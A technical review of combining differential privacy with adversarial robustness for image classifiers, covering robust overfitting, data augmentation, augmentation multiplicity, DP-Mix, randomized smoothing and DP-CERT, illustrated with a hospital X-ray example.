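Bu and Zhang recommend pretraining as a way to limit the loss of both accuracy and robustness. Pretraining clearly improves natural accuracy as long as the public and private images are similar. Xu and Chen pretrained on upright images and then fine-tuned privately on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network's accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. Their analysis suggests that pretraining on very different data can be worse than starting from scratch. Chest X-rays differ from holiday photographs by more than a rotation, so the hospital would do better to look for a network pretrained on public medical images.

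*Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion* (Ke et al., 2025) finds that privately fine-tuning the whole network can distort its pretrained features. *Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports that this damage is limited with well-tuned settings but can be severe without them. Neither result concerns attacks, but both are reasons not to assume that findings for a privately trained last layer also hold for a whole network.

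An obvious next step would be to fine-tune a public, adversarially trained network with DP-SGD. The pretrained layers would then resist altered pixels before passing features to the privately trained layers. No published study seems to have attacked such a network, although Hua and colleagues' findings suggest that it should work better than SimCLRv2. Starting from an ordinary network is risky even without private training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) finds that adversarial fine-tuning of such networks can perform poorly even at small attack sizes, and that varying the attack size during training helps.

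Some recent work combines private training with robustness to changes in a network's *weights* rather than its input images. *DPAdapter* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pretrains a network to withstand such changes, so that the noise of later private training does less damage. Each pretraining step finds the small change to the weights that most increases the loss on a batch of 5,000 public images, computes an ordinary update at the changed weights using 50 other images, and then undoes the change. After private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, this raised natural accuracy from 59.28% to 64.16%. The "robust accuracy" in the paper is accuracy after adding random noise to the weights, and the experiments include no attacks on images. *RPGen* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to networks that generate synthetic images.

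If someone tries private fine-tuning of an adversarially pretrained network, generating the attacks may not take much computing time. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* compared FGSM with seven-step PGD for non-private fine-tuning at γ = 4/255. For one transformer, FGSM's robust accuracy was only 0.11 points lower than PGD's, and its natural accuracy was 1.54 points higher. FGSM did much worse when Mądry and colleagues trained from scratch with a large γ. Nobody has checked whether the fine-tuning result holds with clipping and noise.

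## Why data augmentation helps ordinary adversarial training

One proposed remedy for DP-Adv's modest robustness is data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as shifted or cropped versions. Wu and colleagues criticise Bu, Li and Zhao for not using it, although it works against adversarial attacks. The criticism is one sentence in an appendix, and they don't compare DP-Adv with their own method. Their evidence that augmentation helps comes from *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), which studied adversarial training without privacy.

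Data augmentation helps adversarial training by reducing overfitting, which is a much bigger problem there than in non-adversarial training. Random crops aren't designed to fool a network, so training on them shouldn't teach it much about attacks.

### Robust overfitting

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. Overfitting rarely does much harm in ordinary training of deep networks, so practitioners often train them for as long as they can. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that training this long is harmful in adversarial training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment at γ = 8/255, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first cut and then fell by eight points, while robust accuracy on training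 images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | Attack size γ (l∞) | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Rebuffi and colleagues add that natural accuracy on test images meanwhile keeps rising, so someone who monitored only natural accuracy would miss the problem.

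A plausible reason is that adversarial training is a harder task. The network has to label everything within γ of an image correctly, and 50,000 images may be too few for it to learn to do this on new images. It can still memorize the labels of images it sees hundreds of times. In Rice and colleagues' tests, larger networks reached higher robust accuracy, but it declined in the same way.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from the point in training when its robust accuracy peaked. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to find that point. An 18-layer network chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, almost the same as its best result on the test set (53.3%). Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of newer methods. Plain PGD training, stopped at its peak, reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES.

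They then tried augmentation on the 18-layer network. Cutout blanks out a random square of each image, and MixUp blends two images and their labels. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 51.2% with Cutout and 50.9% with MixUp, both worse than early stopping alone. Stopping training at peak robust accuracy gave 53.3% and 53.7%, hardly an improvement over early stopping alone. Only extra data made a clear difference. Adding 500,000 photographs labelled by another network raised the peak to 59.8%. Two other groups also concluded in 2020 that augmentation beyond simple cropping didn't improve robustness.

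### Why augmentation needed weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues, at DeepMind, got a different answer by combining augmentation with weight averaging. After every training step, the trainer updates a running average of the parameters,

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ,

and tests the network with θ′ instead of θ. With their setting of τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or about ten epochs.

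They trained a 28-layer network with 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using TRADES and early stopping. Their baseline was "pad and crop", which pads each side of an image by four pixels and cuts out a random window of the original size. The best of the more elaborate methods was CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. The table gives robust accuracy at γ = 8/255. The value for CutMix without averaging follows from their comparison of a single network with a pair.

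| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Pad and crop | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

Without averaging, CutMix is slightly worse than cropping, which agrees with the earlier failures, but with averaging it is three points better. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the spread across ten training runs each was 0.39 points for cropping and 0.24 for CutMix.

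Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating the averaged network as an ensemble of its own recent versions. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix keeps robust test accuracy steady late in training, so every version is worth including. When they compared three versions from one run on 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. With cropping alone, later versions are worse than earlier ones, so a long average includes too many bad ones. Cropping therefore did best with a much shorter average, of roughly 130 steps.

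Averaging parameters is equivalent to averaging predictions only if the network's output changes almost linearly with its parameters over the range being averaged, which Rebuffi and colleagues assume. The first row of the table also fits their account poorly. A network trained without augmentation should overfit the most and so gain the least from averaging, but it gains 7.5 points, more than either of the other networks. Averaging probably reduces overfitting itself.

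If DP-Adv doesn't augment its data, the comparison relevant to the criticism is between the first row (no augmentation) and cropping. Cropping is the simplest method in the table, and it produced the largest gain, raising robust accuracy by 11 points without weight averaging.

Some augmentations that help ordinary training don't help adversarial training. MixUp improved on cropping by only 0.9 points, and it worked best when each blend stayed close to one of the original images. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that robust networks need intact fine detail, which blending damages across the whole image, while a patch leaves the area around it unchanged. An earlier version of the work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), reports that AutoAugment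 and RandAugment, two automated recipes designed to improve natural accuracy, did so but lowered robust accuracy.

### Generated images and the current record

The best earlier robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data was 57.14%, from a network with 267 million parameters. CutMix raised this to 60.07%, and generated images gave an even larger gain.

They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures, on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used it to generate a million new ones. With these images added, the large network reached 63.58%, and 64.20% with CutMix as well. Two other kinds of generator helped much less. A hospital that trained such a generator on its X-rays would have to count that use against the privacy budget.

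To find out why, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each source and found each one's closest match among the training set, the test set and the other images from that source. For CutMix, the closest match was a training image 84% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For the diffusion model, the shares were 22% and 20%. CutMix mostly produces variations on training images, while the diffusion model's images are about as close to the test set as to the training set.

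Most of the progress since then has come from generated images. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that methods without extra or generated data have improved robust accuracy by only about one point a year since 2018. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still describes adversarial training on diffusion-generated images as the state of the art, and uses up to 50 million of them for CIFAR-10.

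In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at l∞ 8/255 was 73.71%, with a natural accuracy of 93.68%. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04%. All of the top ten entries used at least 20 million generated images. The second entry had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its unusual design reduced that to 73.10%.

The leading network, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), used 300 million generated images, 6,000 for every real one. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report a slightly better result, 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, for a vision transformer that the leaderboard didn't list. In a shorter test with a smaller transformer, accuracy under 40-step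 PGD rose from 56.85% with real images alone to 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one. They didn't use early stopping, relying on the generated data to limit overfitting.

Adding still more data and larger networks will eventually stop helping. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted the adversarial loss with

A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. Even with unlimited images as good as real ones, the fit predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy.

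Part of the reason is that some attacks change what the picture shows. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They combined their answers with GPT-4's and judged that the labelled object was no longer recognisable in 727 of them, some of which clearly showed a different object. If people got all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The panel was very small, but on its figures the best networks are much closer to human performance than a score of 74% suggests.

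### What augmentation repairs

In these experiments, augmentation helps mainly by narrowing the gap in performance between training images and new ones. It reduces the late decline that Rice and colleagues found and also raises peak performance. When Rebuffi and colleagues stopped every run early, cropping still made a difference of 11 points. Augmentation probably helps because a network that never sees exactly the same image twice can learn for longer before memorising becomes useful.

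If this is right, augmentation should help little once something else has reduced the overfitting, and the results with extra data mostly support this. With half a million additional real photographs, adding CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of the 36-million-parameter network from 63.05% to 62.06%. With a million generated images, CutMix left that network's robust accuracy unchanged at 60.73%. Only the 267-million-parameter network still gained from CutMix in both cases, by less than a percentage point.

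Network size matters because augmentation makes the training images harder to fit. An 18-layer network gained only 1.8 points of robust accuracy from CutMix and lost 2.6 points of natural accuracy. Most networks trained with DP-Adv are smaller.

If a network withstands attacks on 80% of its training images but only 50% of its test images, reducing overfitting could raise its test robustness by up to 30 percentage points. If the figures were 45% and 43%, it could add only two points, and the harder training images that augmentation creates might lower robustness by more than that. Private networks probably resemble the second case, since Thakkar and colleagues found theirs about as accurate on new images as on training images. If so, augmentation would have to help DP-Adv in some other way, which experiments without privacy can't test.

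## Data augmentation inside private training

Augmentation that helps in ordinary training can reduce accuracy under DP-SGD. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) found that the usual method of training on one randomly cropped or flipped copy of each image lowered both training and validation accuracy. They restored the benefit with augmentation multiplicity, which uses many copies of each image in every step. Later work applied the same idea to robustness.

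### Augmentation multiplicity

De and colleagues believe that a single random copy fails because it makes each image's gradient more variable, so training needs more steps. Ordinary training can simply run for longer, but in private training every step uses up privacy budget. Averaging over several copies removes most of the extra variation. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch of images.
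2. Make K randomly altered copies of each image.
3. Compute the gradient on every copy and average the K gradients that belong to the same image.
4. Clip each average to length C.
5. Add up the clipped averages, add noise and update the parameters as in DP-SGD.

As a formula, with xᵢⱼ for the j-th copy of image i and ξ for a vector of standard Gaussian noise, the update is

θ ← θ − (η/B) · [ Σᵢ clip( (1/K) · Σⱼ ∇loss(θ, xᵢⱼ, yᵢ) ) + σC·ξ ].

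One patient can still move the sum by at most C, so K has no effect on ε.

Suppose the clipping norm C is 1 and two crops of an X-ray have the gradients (2, 1) and (0, 1). If DP-SGD uses only one crop, it adds either (0.89, 0.45) or (0, 1) to the sum, depending on which crop is drawn. If it uses both, it averages the gradients to (1, 1) and clips the result to (0.71, 0.71). Averaging over 16 random crops instead of using one reduces the variation from cropping to about a quarter, while the privacy noise stays the same.

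De and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with a 40-layer network. They added changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

| Change | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, batches of 256, no augmentation | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| Group normalization (within a single image) | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 73.4% | 70.0% |
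| Weight standardization (rescaled filters) | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| 16 copies of each image | 79.4% | 78.4% |
| Averaging the parameters over recent steps | 81.5% | 79.7% |

With larger batches and 32 copies, the network reached 81.4% on the test set, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier result at a similar privacy budget. At ε = 3 the lead was much smaller, 70.7% against 69.3%. The table shows that not all of the improvement is due to augmentation.

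The copies may also help by keeping more images contributing to training. *TAN Without a Burn* (2022) plots the lengths of the averaged gradients during private training. Without augmentation, more and more images ended up with a gradient near zero, so they added almost nothing to the sum while the noise stayed the same size. With strong augmentation, the lengths stayed more concentrated throughout training.

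### Mixing copies, and a retest

MixUp doesn't fit this scheme because it blends different patients' images. In *DP-Mix*, Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues (2023) first tried to work around this by clipping the average gradient of each pair of images, which requires twice the noise. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, clipping in pairs cut accuracy from 72.5% to 49.7%, and adding MixUp raised it only to 50.1%.

Their better method blends copies of the *same* image. The trainer makes 16 crops and flips of one X-ray, blends random pairs of them to make about 16 more copies, and averages all the gradients before clipping. The label stays the same because both halves of a blend show the same patient. This raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.8% at ε = 8. The gain didn't come just from having more copies, since going from 16 to 32 plain copies made no difference.

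A second version also blends in synthetic images from a public generator, which use no privacy budget because the generator was not trained on the private data. With a pretrained network at ε = 1, this raised accuracy on Caltech-256, a set of everyday-object photographs, from 81.2% to 89.7%. On satellite images it lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 92.6%, probably because the generator's images looked little like the real ones, which could easily happen with hospital X-rays too.

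*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) retested 11 recent techniques for private training, including augmentation multiplicity and DP-Mix. Bao and Bindschaedler both also worked on *DP-Mix*. They reproduced the original results of all 11 techniques, but only seven fully delivered the claimed improvement in new settings. Augmentation multiplicity and DP-Mix still helped on CIFAR-10, though the gains nearly vanished at strict privacy budgets.

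| ε | No augmentation | 16 copies | DP-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.19% | 32.42% | 32.57% |
| 0.5 | 47.00% | 48.98% | 49.14% |
| 1 | 52.75% | 56.06% | 57.24% |
| 8 | 71.68% | 77.79% | 78.49% |

These are averages of three runs, and at ε = 0.1 the runs vary by about a point, so the differences in the first row are not meaningful. Bao and Bindschaedler also trained one private network 500 times at ε = 8 with different random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%, so an apparent improvement from one single run to another could easily be due to the seed.

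At ε = 1, hand-designed image features helped more than augmentation. Tramèr and Boneh's method, which trains a network on these features, scored 60.9%, about four points higher than augmentation multiplicity. At ε = 8, it scored six points lower.

### When cropping itself adds privacy

Cropping can also strengthen the privacy guarantee, but only for a narrower kind of privacy. *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping* (Durmaz, Schuchardt et al., 2026) considers images in which only a small part is sensitive, such as a licence plate in a street scene. It defines two datasets as neighbours if they differ only inside one rectangular patch of one image. If a random crop leaves out the patch, the gradient can't depend on it, so the patch affects fewer training steps than the image does.

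Take an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a crop of 400 by 400 and a sensitive patch of 50 by 50 in the middle. There are 601 possible horizontal positions for the crop, and in 449 of them it overlaps the patch's columns. The same goes for the vertical positions, so the crop includes some of the patch about 56% of the time. If the batch contains 1% of the images, the patch's effective sampling rate is 0.56%. With sampling rate q, a step that would be (ε′, δ′)-private for an image in the batch has

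ε = log(1 + q·(e^ε′ − 1)) and δ = q·δ′.

For ε′ = 1, the step's ε therefore falls from 0.0170 to 0.0095. It would fall much further for a patch in the corner, but a guarantee that covers patches anywhere in the image has to use the worst position.

Durmaz and colleagues tested this on networks that label every pixel of a street scene and found a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The standard augmentation for CIFAR-10 would gain nothing in the worst case, because it pads a 32-pixel image to 40 pixels and crops it back to 32, so every crop includes the middle of the picture.

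Augmentation multiplicity also weakens this effect. If the trainer averages 16 independent crops of the large image, the chance that none of them touches the central patch is about two in a million. In adversarial training, if the attack runs on the whole image before cropping, its changes outside the patch can depend on what is inside it, so the trainer would have to crop before attacking.

For the hospital, patch-level privacy could protect a name printed on an X-ray. It wouldn't hide that the patient was in the training set.

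### Randomized smoothing

Certified robustness is a proved lower bound on how far an attacker must alter an input to change the prediction. PixelDP, the basis of SecureSGD, was an early method for proving such a bound. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), which introduced PixelDP, calls adversarial training a "best effort" defence because it guarantees nothing about any individual prediction.

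Randomized smoothing also adds noise to the input, but it has a tighter proof. It takes a trained network, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ω to every pixel of an image and records the prediction. After repeating this thousands of times with fresh noise, it returns the most common class. If the top class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, no alteration with an l2 length below

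r = (ω/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28.

Suppose the hospital uses ω = 0.25 and the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies of an X-ray as "collapsed lung". The radius is then 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. The proof works because the noisy copies of the original X-ray overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered one. An alteration of length 0.2 could lower the vote for "collapsed lung" to 68% at worst, and one of length 0.32 could lower it to 50%.

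More noise makes a given radius easier to certify if the network can still classify the noisy image correctly. With two classes, a radius of 0.25 requires 84% of the votes at ω = 0.25, 69% at ω = 0.5 and 60% at ω = 1. But the noise is large compared with the alterations it guards against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with ω = 0.25 has a length of about 14, more than 50 times the radius of 0.25. A network that wasn't trained on such noisy images will usually misclassify them.

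Nobody can compute the exact shares, so the trainer estimates them from a sample and allows for sampling error. Wu and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. With these settings, the largest radius they can certify is about 3.2ω, or 0.8 at ω = 0.25, even if all 10,000 votes agree.

### DP-CERT

Wu and colleagues combined randomized smoothing with augmentation multiplicity and called the result DP-CERT. Training and prediction go as follows:

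1. **Make copies.** For each image in the batch, the trainer makes K copies, either by adding Gaussian noise with the same ω that the smoothing will use or by running an attack. The original stays in the batch too, which Wu and colleagues found improves robustness.
2. **Average.** The loss for an image is the average over the original and its copies. The trainer can add a regularizer, an extra term that favours stable predictions.
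3. **Train privately.** DP-SGD clips the gradient of that average, adds noise and updates the network.
4. **Smooth.** Once training is over, every prediction uses randomized smoothing. This costs no further privacy because it needs only the finished network.

The adversarial copies come from SmoothAdv, a form of PGD that attacks the smoothed network. For each image, it searches for the change within an l2 limit that most lowers the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies.

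Wu and colleagues tried two regularizers, both using copies of each example with Gaussian noise added. Stability training penalizes differences between the model's predictions for the original and for the noisy copies. MACER estimates the certified radius during training and penalizes correct predictions whose radius is too small.

They trained a small network from scratch on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with two copies per image. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with one copy. All the private networks had ε = 3. In the CIFAR-10 table, natural accuracy is for the network trained for ω = 0.25, without smoothing. The other columns give certified accuracy at radius 0.25, the share of test images that the smoothed network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25.

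| Training | Natural accuracy | ω = 0.25 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not private | 94.79% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.74% | 3.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian copies | 87.61% | 41.8% | 35.5% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial copies | 87.89% | 44.3% | 31.9% | 21.0% |
| Gaussian copies, stability training | 88.53% | 41.6% | 35.4% | 25.0% |
| Gaussian copies, MACER | 87.52% | 41.7% | 35.2% | 22.3% |

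The gain over DP-SGD is very large and lowers natural accuracy by about two points. But a network that gave every image the same label would be certified on 10% of images, so the networks in the first two rows can't classify noisy images at all. The ordinary network fails too, so privacy isn't the cause. Slow convergence isn't the cause either, since Wu and colleagues tested DP-SGD with a clipping rule that converges better, and it scored 2.8% at ω = 0.25.

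Most of the improvement therefore comes from training the network on noisy copies of the data. To measure how much privacy reduces performance, we'd need a non-private network trained on the same copies, which the comparison doesn't include.

DP-SGD's shortfall is smaller on easier images. On MNIST with ω = 0.25, certified accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary training, 88.3% with DP-SGD alone, 95.7% with Gaussian copies added and 96.0% with adversarial ones. Wu and colleagues take DP-SGD's gain over ordinary training as a sign that private training doesn't always harm robustness. At ω = 1.0, though, accuracy fell to 10.4% with DP-SGD alone, compared with 85.6% with Gaussian copies.

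#### Gaussian or adversarial copies

Adversarial copies are 2.5 points ahead on CIFAR-10 at ω = 0.25 and about four points behind at the two higher noise levels. The results table doesn't include the spread between runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that all four variants perform about equally well and advise against adversarial copies, which make training much slower. They recommend plain Gaussian copies for networks trained from scratch, and stability training for pretrained ones because it keeps natural accuracy highest.

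This is sensible advice for a hospital that wants certificates, but it isn't evidence against DP-Adv, because Wu and colleagues measured certified accuracy and describe DP-Adv's aim of resisting actual attacks as separate from their own. Their adversarial copies may also have been weak on CIFAR-10. The attack formula averages over as many noisy samples as there are copies. If the code did the same, then with one copy per image the attack used only one noisy sample at a time.

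Certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST hardly changed with the number of copies. It stayed about the same even when Wu and colleagues used no extra copies and replaced each original with a single noisy version. So augmentation multiplicity, the part of DP-CERT that handles privacy, doesn't seem to be what makes it robust. DP-Adv also replaces each image with one altered version. Wu and colleagues recommend few copies because these train faster and preserve natural accuracy better, whereas De and colleagues found that natural accuracy rose with more copies. The two groups used very different copies, and a network learns less about clean images from a noisy image than from a crop.

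#### Comparison with earlier methods

Wu and colleagues also compared DP-CERT with SecureSGD, StoBatch and TransDenoiser, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2022. TransDenoiser fine-tunes a pretrained classifier and puts a denoising network in front of it to clean up each noisy image. During training, it adds noise to the gradients with respect to the input, in a form designed to give the same privacy guarantee with less noise.

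DP-CERT had higher certified accuracy than all three on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues report that its best version was over 250% better than TransDenoiser, the strongest of the three, at an l2 radius of 0.7. That would be more than 3.5 times TransDenoiser's certified accuracy, though the abstract's "2.5×" could mean a smaller gain. Percentage gains also look impressive at large radii because every method certifies so few images there.

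None of the earlier methods had code that Wu and colleagues could readily use, so they copied all three sets of results from Tang and colleagues' paper and matched its settings. The networks still differed, because TransDenoiser used VGG16, a design from 2014, and DP-CERT used a much smaller transformer from 2021. Some of DP-CERT's lead may come from its better network. If the copied figures for SecureSGD and StoBatch rest on PixelDP's looser bound, some of its lead over those two comes from a tighter bound.

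DP-CERT's clearest advantage is simplicity. It needs no autoencoder or denoiser, and adding it to any DP-SGD code takes a few changes.

#### What the copies change in the network

To find the reason, Wu and colleagues measured how steeply the loss rises when the pixels of individual MNIST images change. FGSM and PGD follow this gradient. After DP-SGD, most test images had small gradients, but a second group had very large ones. They attribute this second group to clipping, which limits the influence of hard or unusual images, so the network never properly learns them. Gaussian copies shifted the whole distribution towards smaller gradients.

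Wu and colleagues also estimated a local Lipschitz constant for each image, the largest change in the network's features per unit of change in the pixels. For private networks, this predicted the certified radius better than the gradient did. It also covers a neighbourhood of the image, so gradients that vanish at one point are less likely to distort it. But they estimated it with a PGD-style search, which can miss the largest change.

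A smoother network should also be harder to attack with PGD. This is the best reason to expect some kind of augmentation to help DP-Adv, and it is unrelated to overfitting.

### Certificates that also cover the training data

An attacker might tamper with the training set as well as the test image, for example by planting X-rays that train the network to react to a hidden mark. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies predictions against both kinds of tampering at once. It uses DP-SGD to limit the effect of adding or removing up to R training examples, and Gaussian noise on the test image to limit the effect of altering its pixels. A privacy accountant then combines the two limits.

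The prediction is a vote over many trained networks and many noisy copies of the image. Suppose the privacy accounting gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 for the whole attack, on both the training set and the image. If "collapsed lung" has 90% of the votes and "healthy" has 10%, the attack can reduce the share for "collapsed lung" only to e^−0.5 × (0.90 − 0.01), or about 54%. "Healthy" can then have at most 46%, so the prediction is certified. With ε = 0.6, the share for "collapsed lung" could fall to 49%, and the prediction would not be certified. The actual method checks every useful pair of ε and δ and treats additions and removals separately, which gives a tighter result.

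The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, and for a hospital it would also use up privacy budget, because every network is trained on the same patients' data. A certificate against planted X-rays therefore doesn't automatically guarantee strong privacy for the real ones.

### Does the argument for augmentation carry over to DP-Adv?

Rebuffi and colleagues, who trained without privacy, found that augmentation helped mainly by reducing robust overfitting. Private networks seem to have less overfitting to reduce. Just before De and colleagues added the 16 copies, their network was only 3.5 percentage points more accurate on training images than on validation images.

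Even so, the copies raised validation accuracy by 7.2 points. Training accuracy rose by 4.7 points and the gap between training and validation accuracy narrowed by 2.5, so about two thirds of the improvement came from learning the training images better, whereas a remedy for overfitting usually makes them harder to fit. In their other experiments, De and colleagues similarly found that methods meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, lowered accuracy on both sets of images, and that whatever raised training accuracy usually raised test accuracy too.

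So augmentation can improve natural accuracy in private training even when there is little overfitting to reduce. Robust accuracy might behave differently, because a network can have a small gap between training and test accuracy on clean images but a large one under attack. The privacy guarantee rules out a large gap only when ε is very small. If we ignore δ, a network with 40% robust accuracy on new images could have robust accuracy on its training images as high as 97% at ε = 3, 78% at ε = 1 and 44% at ε = 0.1. Running PGD on both the training and test images would measure the actual gap for a network trained with DP-Adv.

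There are also practical reasons why Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe may not transfer:

- **Cropping.** Ordinary adversarial training uses one random crop per image. De and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy under DP-SGD, so DP-Adv would probably need several crops, each with its own attack. With 16 crops and ten PGD steps, each image needs 176 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of 11.
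- **CutMix.** This would mix different patients' data. Bao and colleagues suggest applying it to copies of a single image, but then it no longer mixes labels or brings in anything new.
- **Noise.** If Xu and Chen are right that privacy noise itself makes a network easier to fool, reducing overfitting won't remove that weakness.

Weight averaging, which was necessary for CutMix to work, should transfer easily to private training. It uses only parameters that are already private, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, and it raised validation accuracy by another 1.3 points in De and colleagues' experiments.

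DP-CERT's results can't settle the matter because they measure certified accuracy, which is a lower limit on the robustness of the smoothed network, whereas accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on the robustness of the network attacked. The attack sizes also differ greatly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a certified l2 radius of 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image covers an l∞ attack only up to about 1.2/255. An l∞ attack of 8/255, a common size in CIFAR-10 tests, can have an l2 length of 1.74.

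No published experiment seems to have added standard augmentation, such as crops and flips, to DP-Adv and measured accuracy under PGD. *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?* (2022) used a similar setup, combining DP-SGD at ε between 1.7 and 7 with training data that was 10% to 40% adversarial. Several parties trained a network together on CIFAR-10 or on scans for childhood pneumonia, and the network was attacked with FGSM, PGD and FAB at 8/255. The study compared privacy budgets, attacks and shares of adversarial data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. A direct test would train DP-Adv with no crops, one crop and 16 crops per image at the same ε, then attack all three networks.
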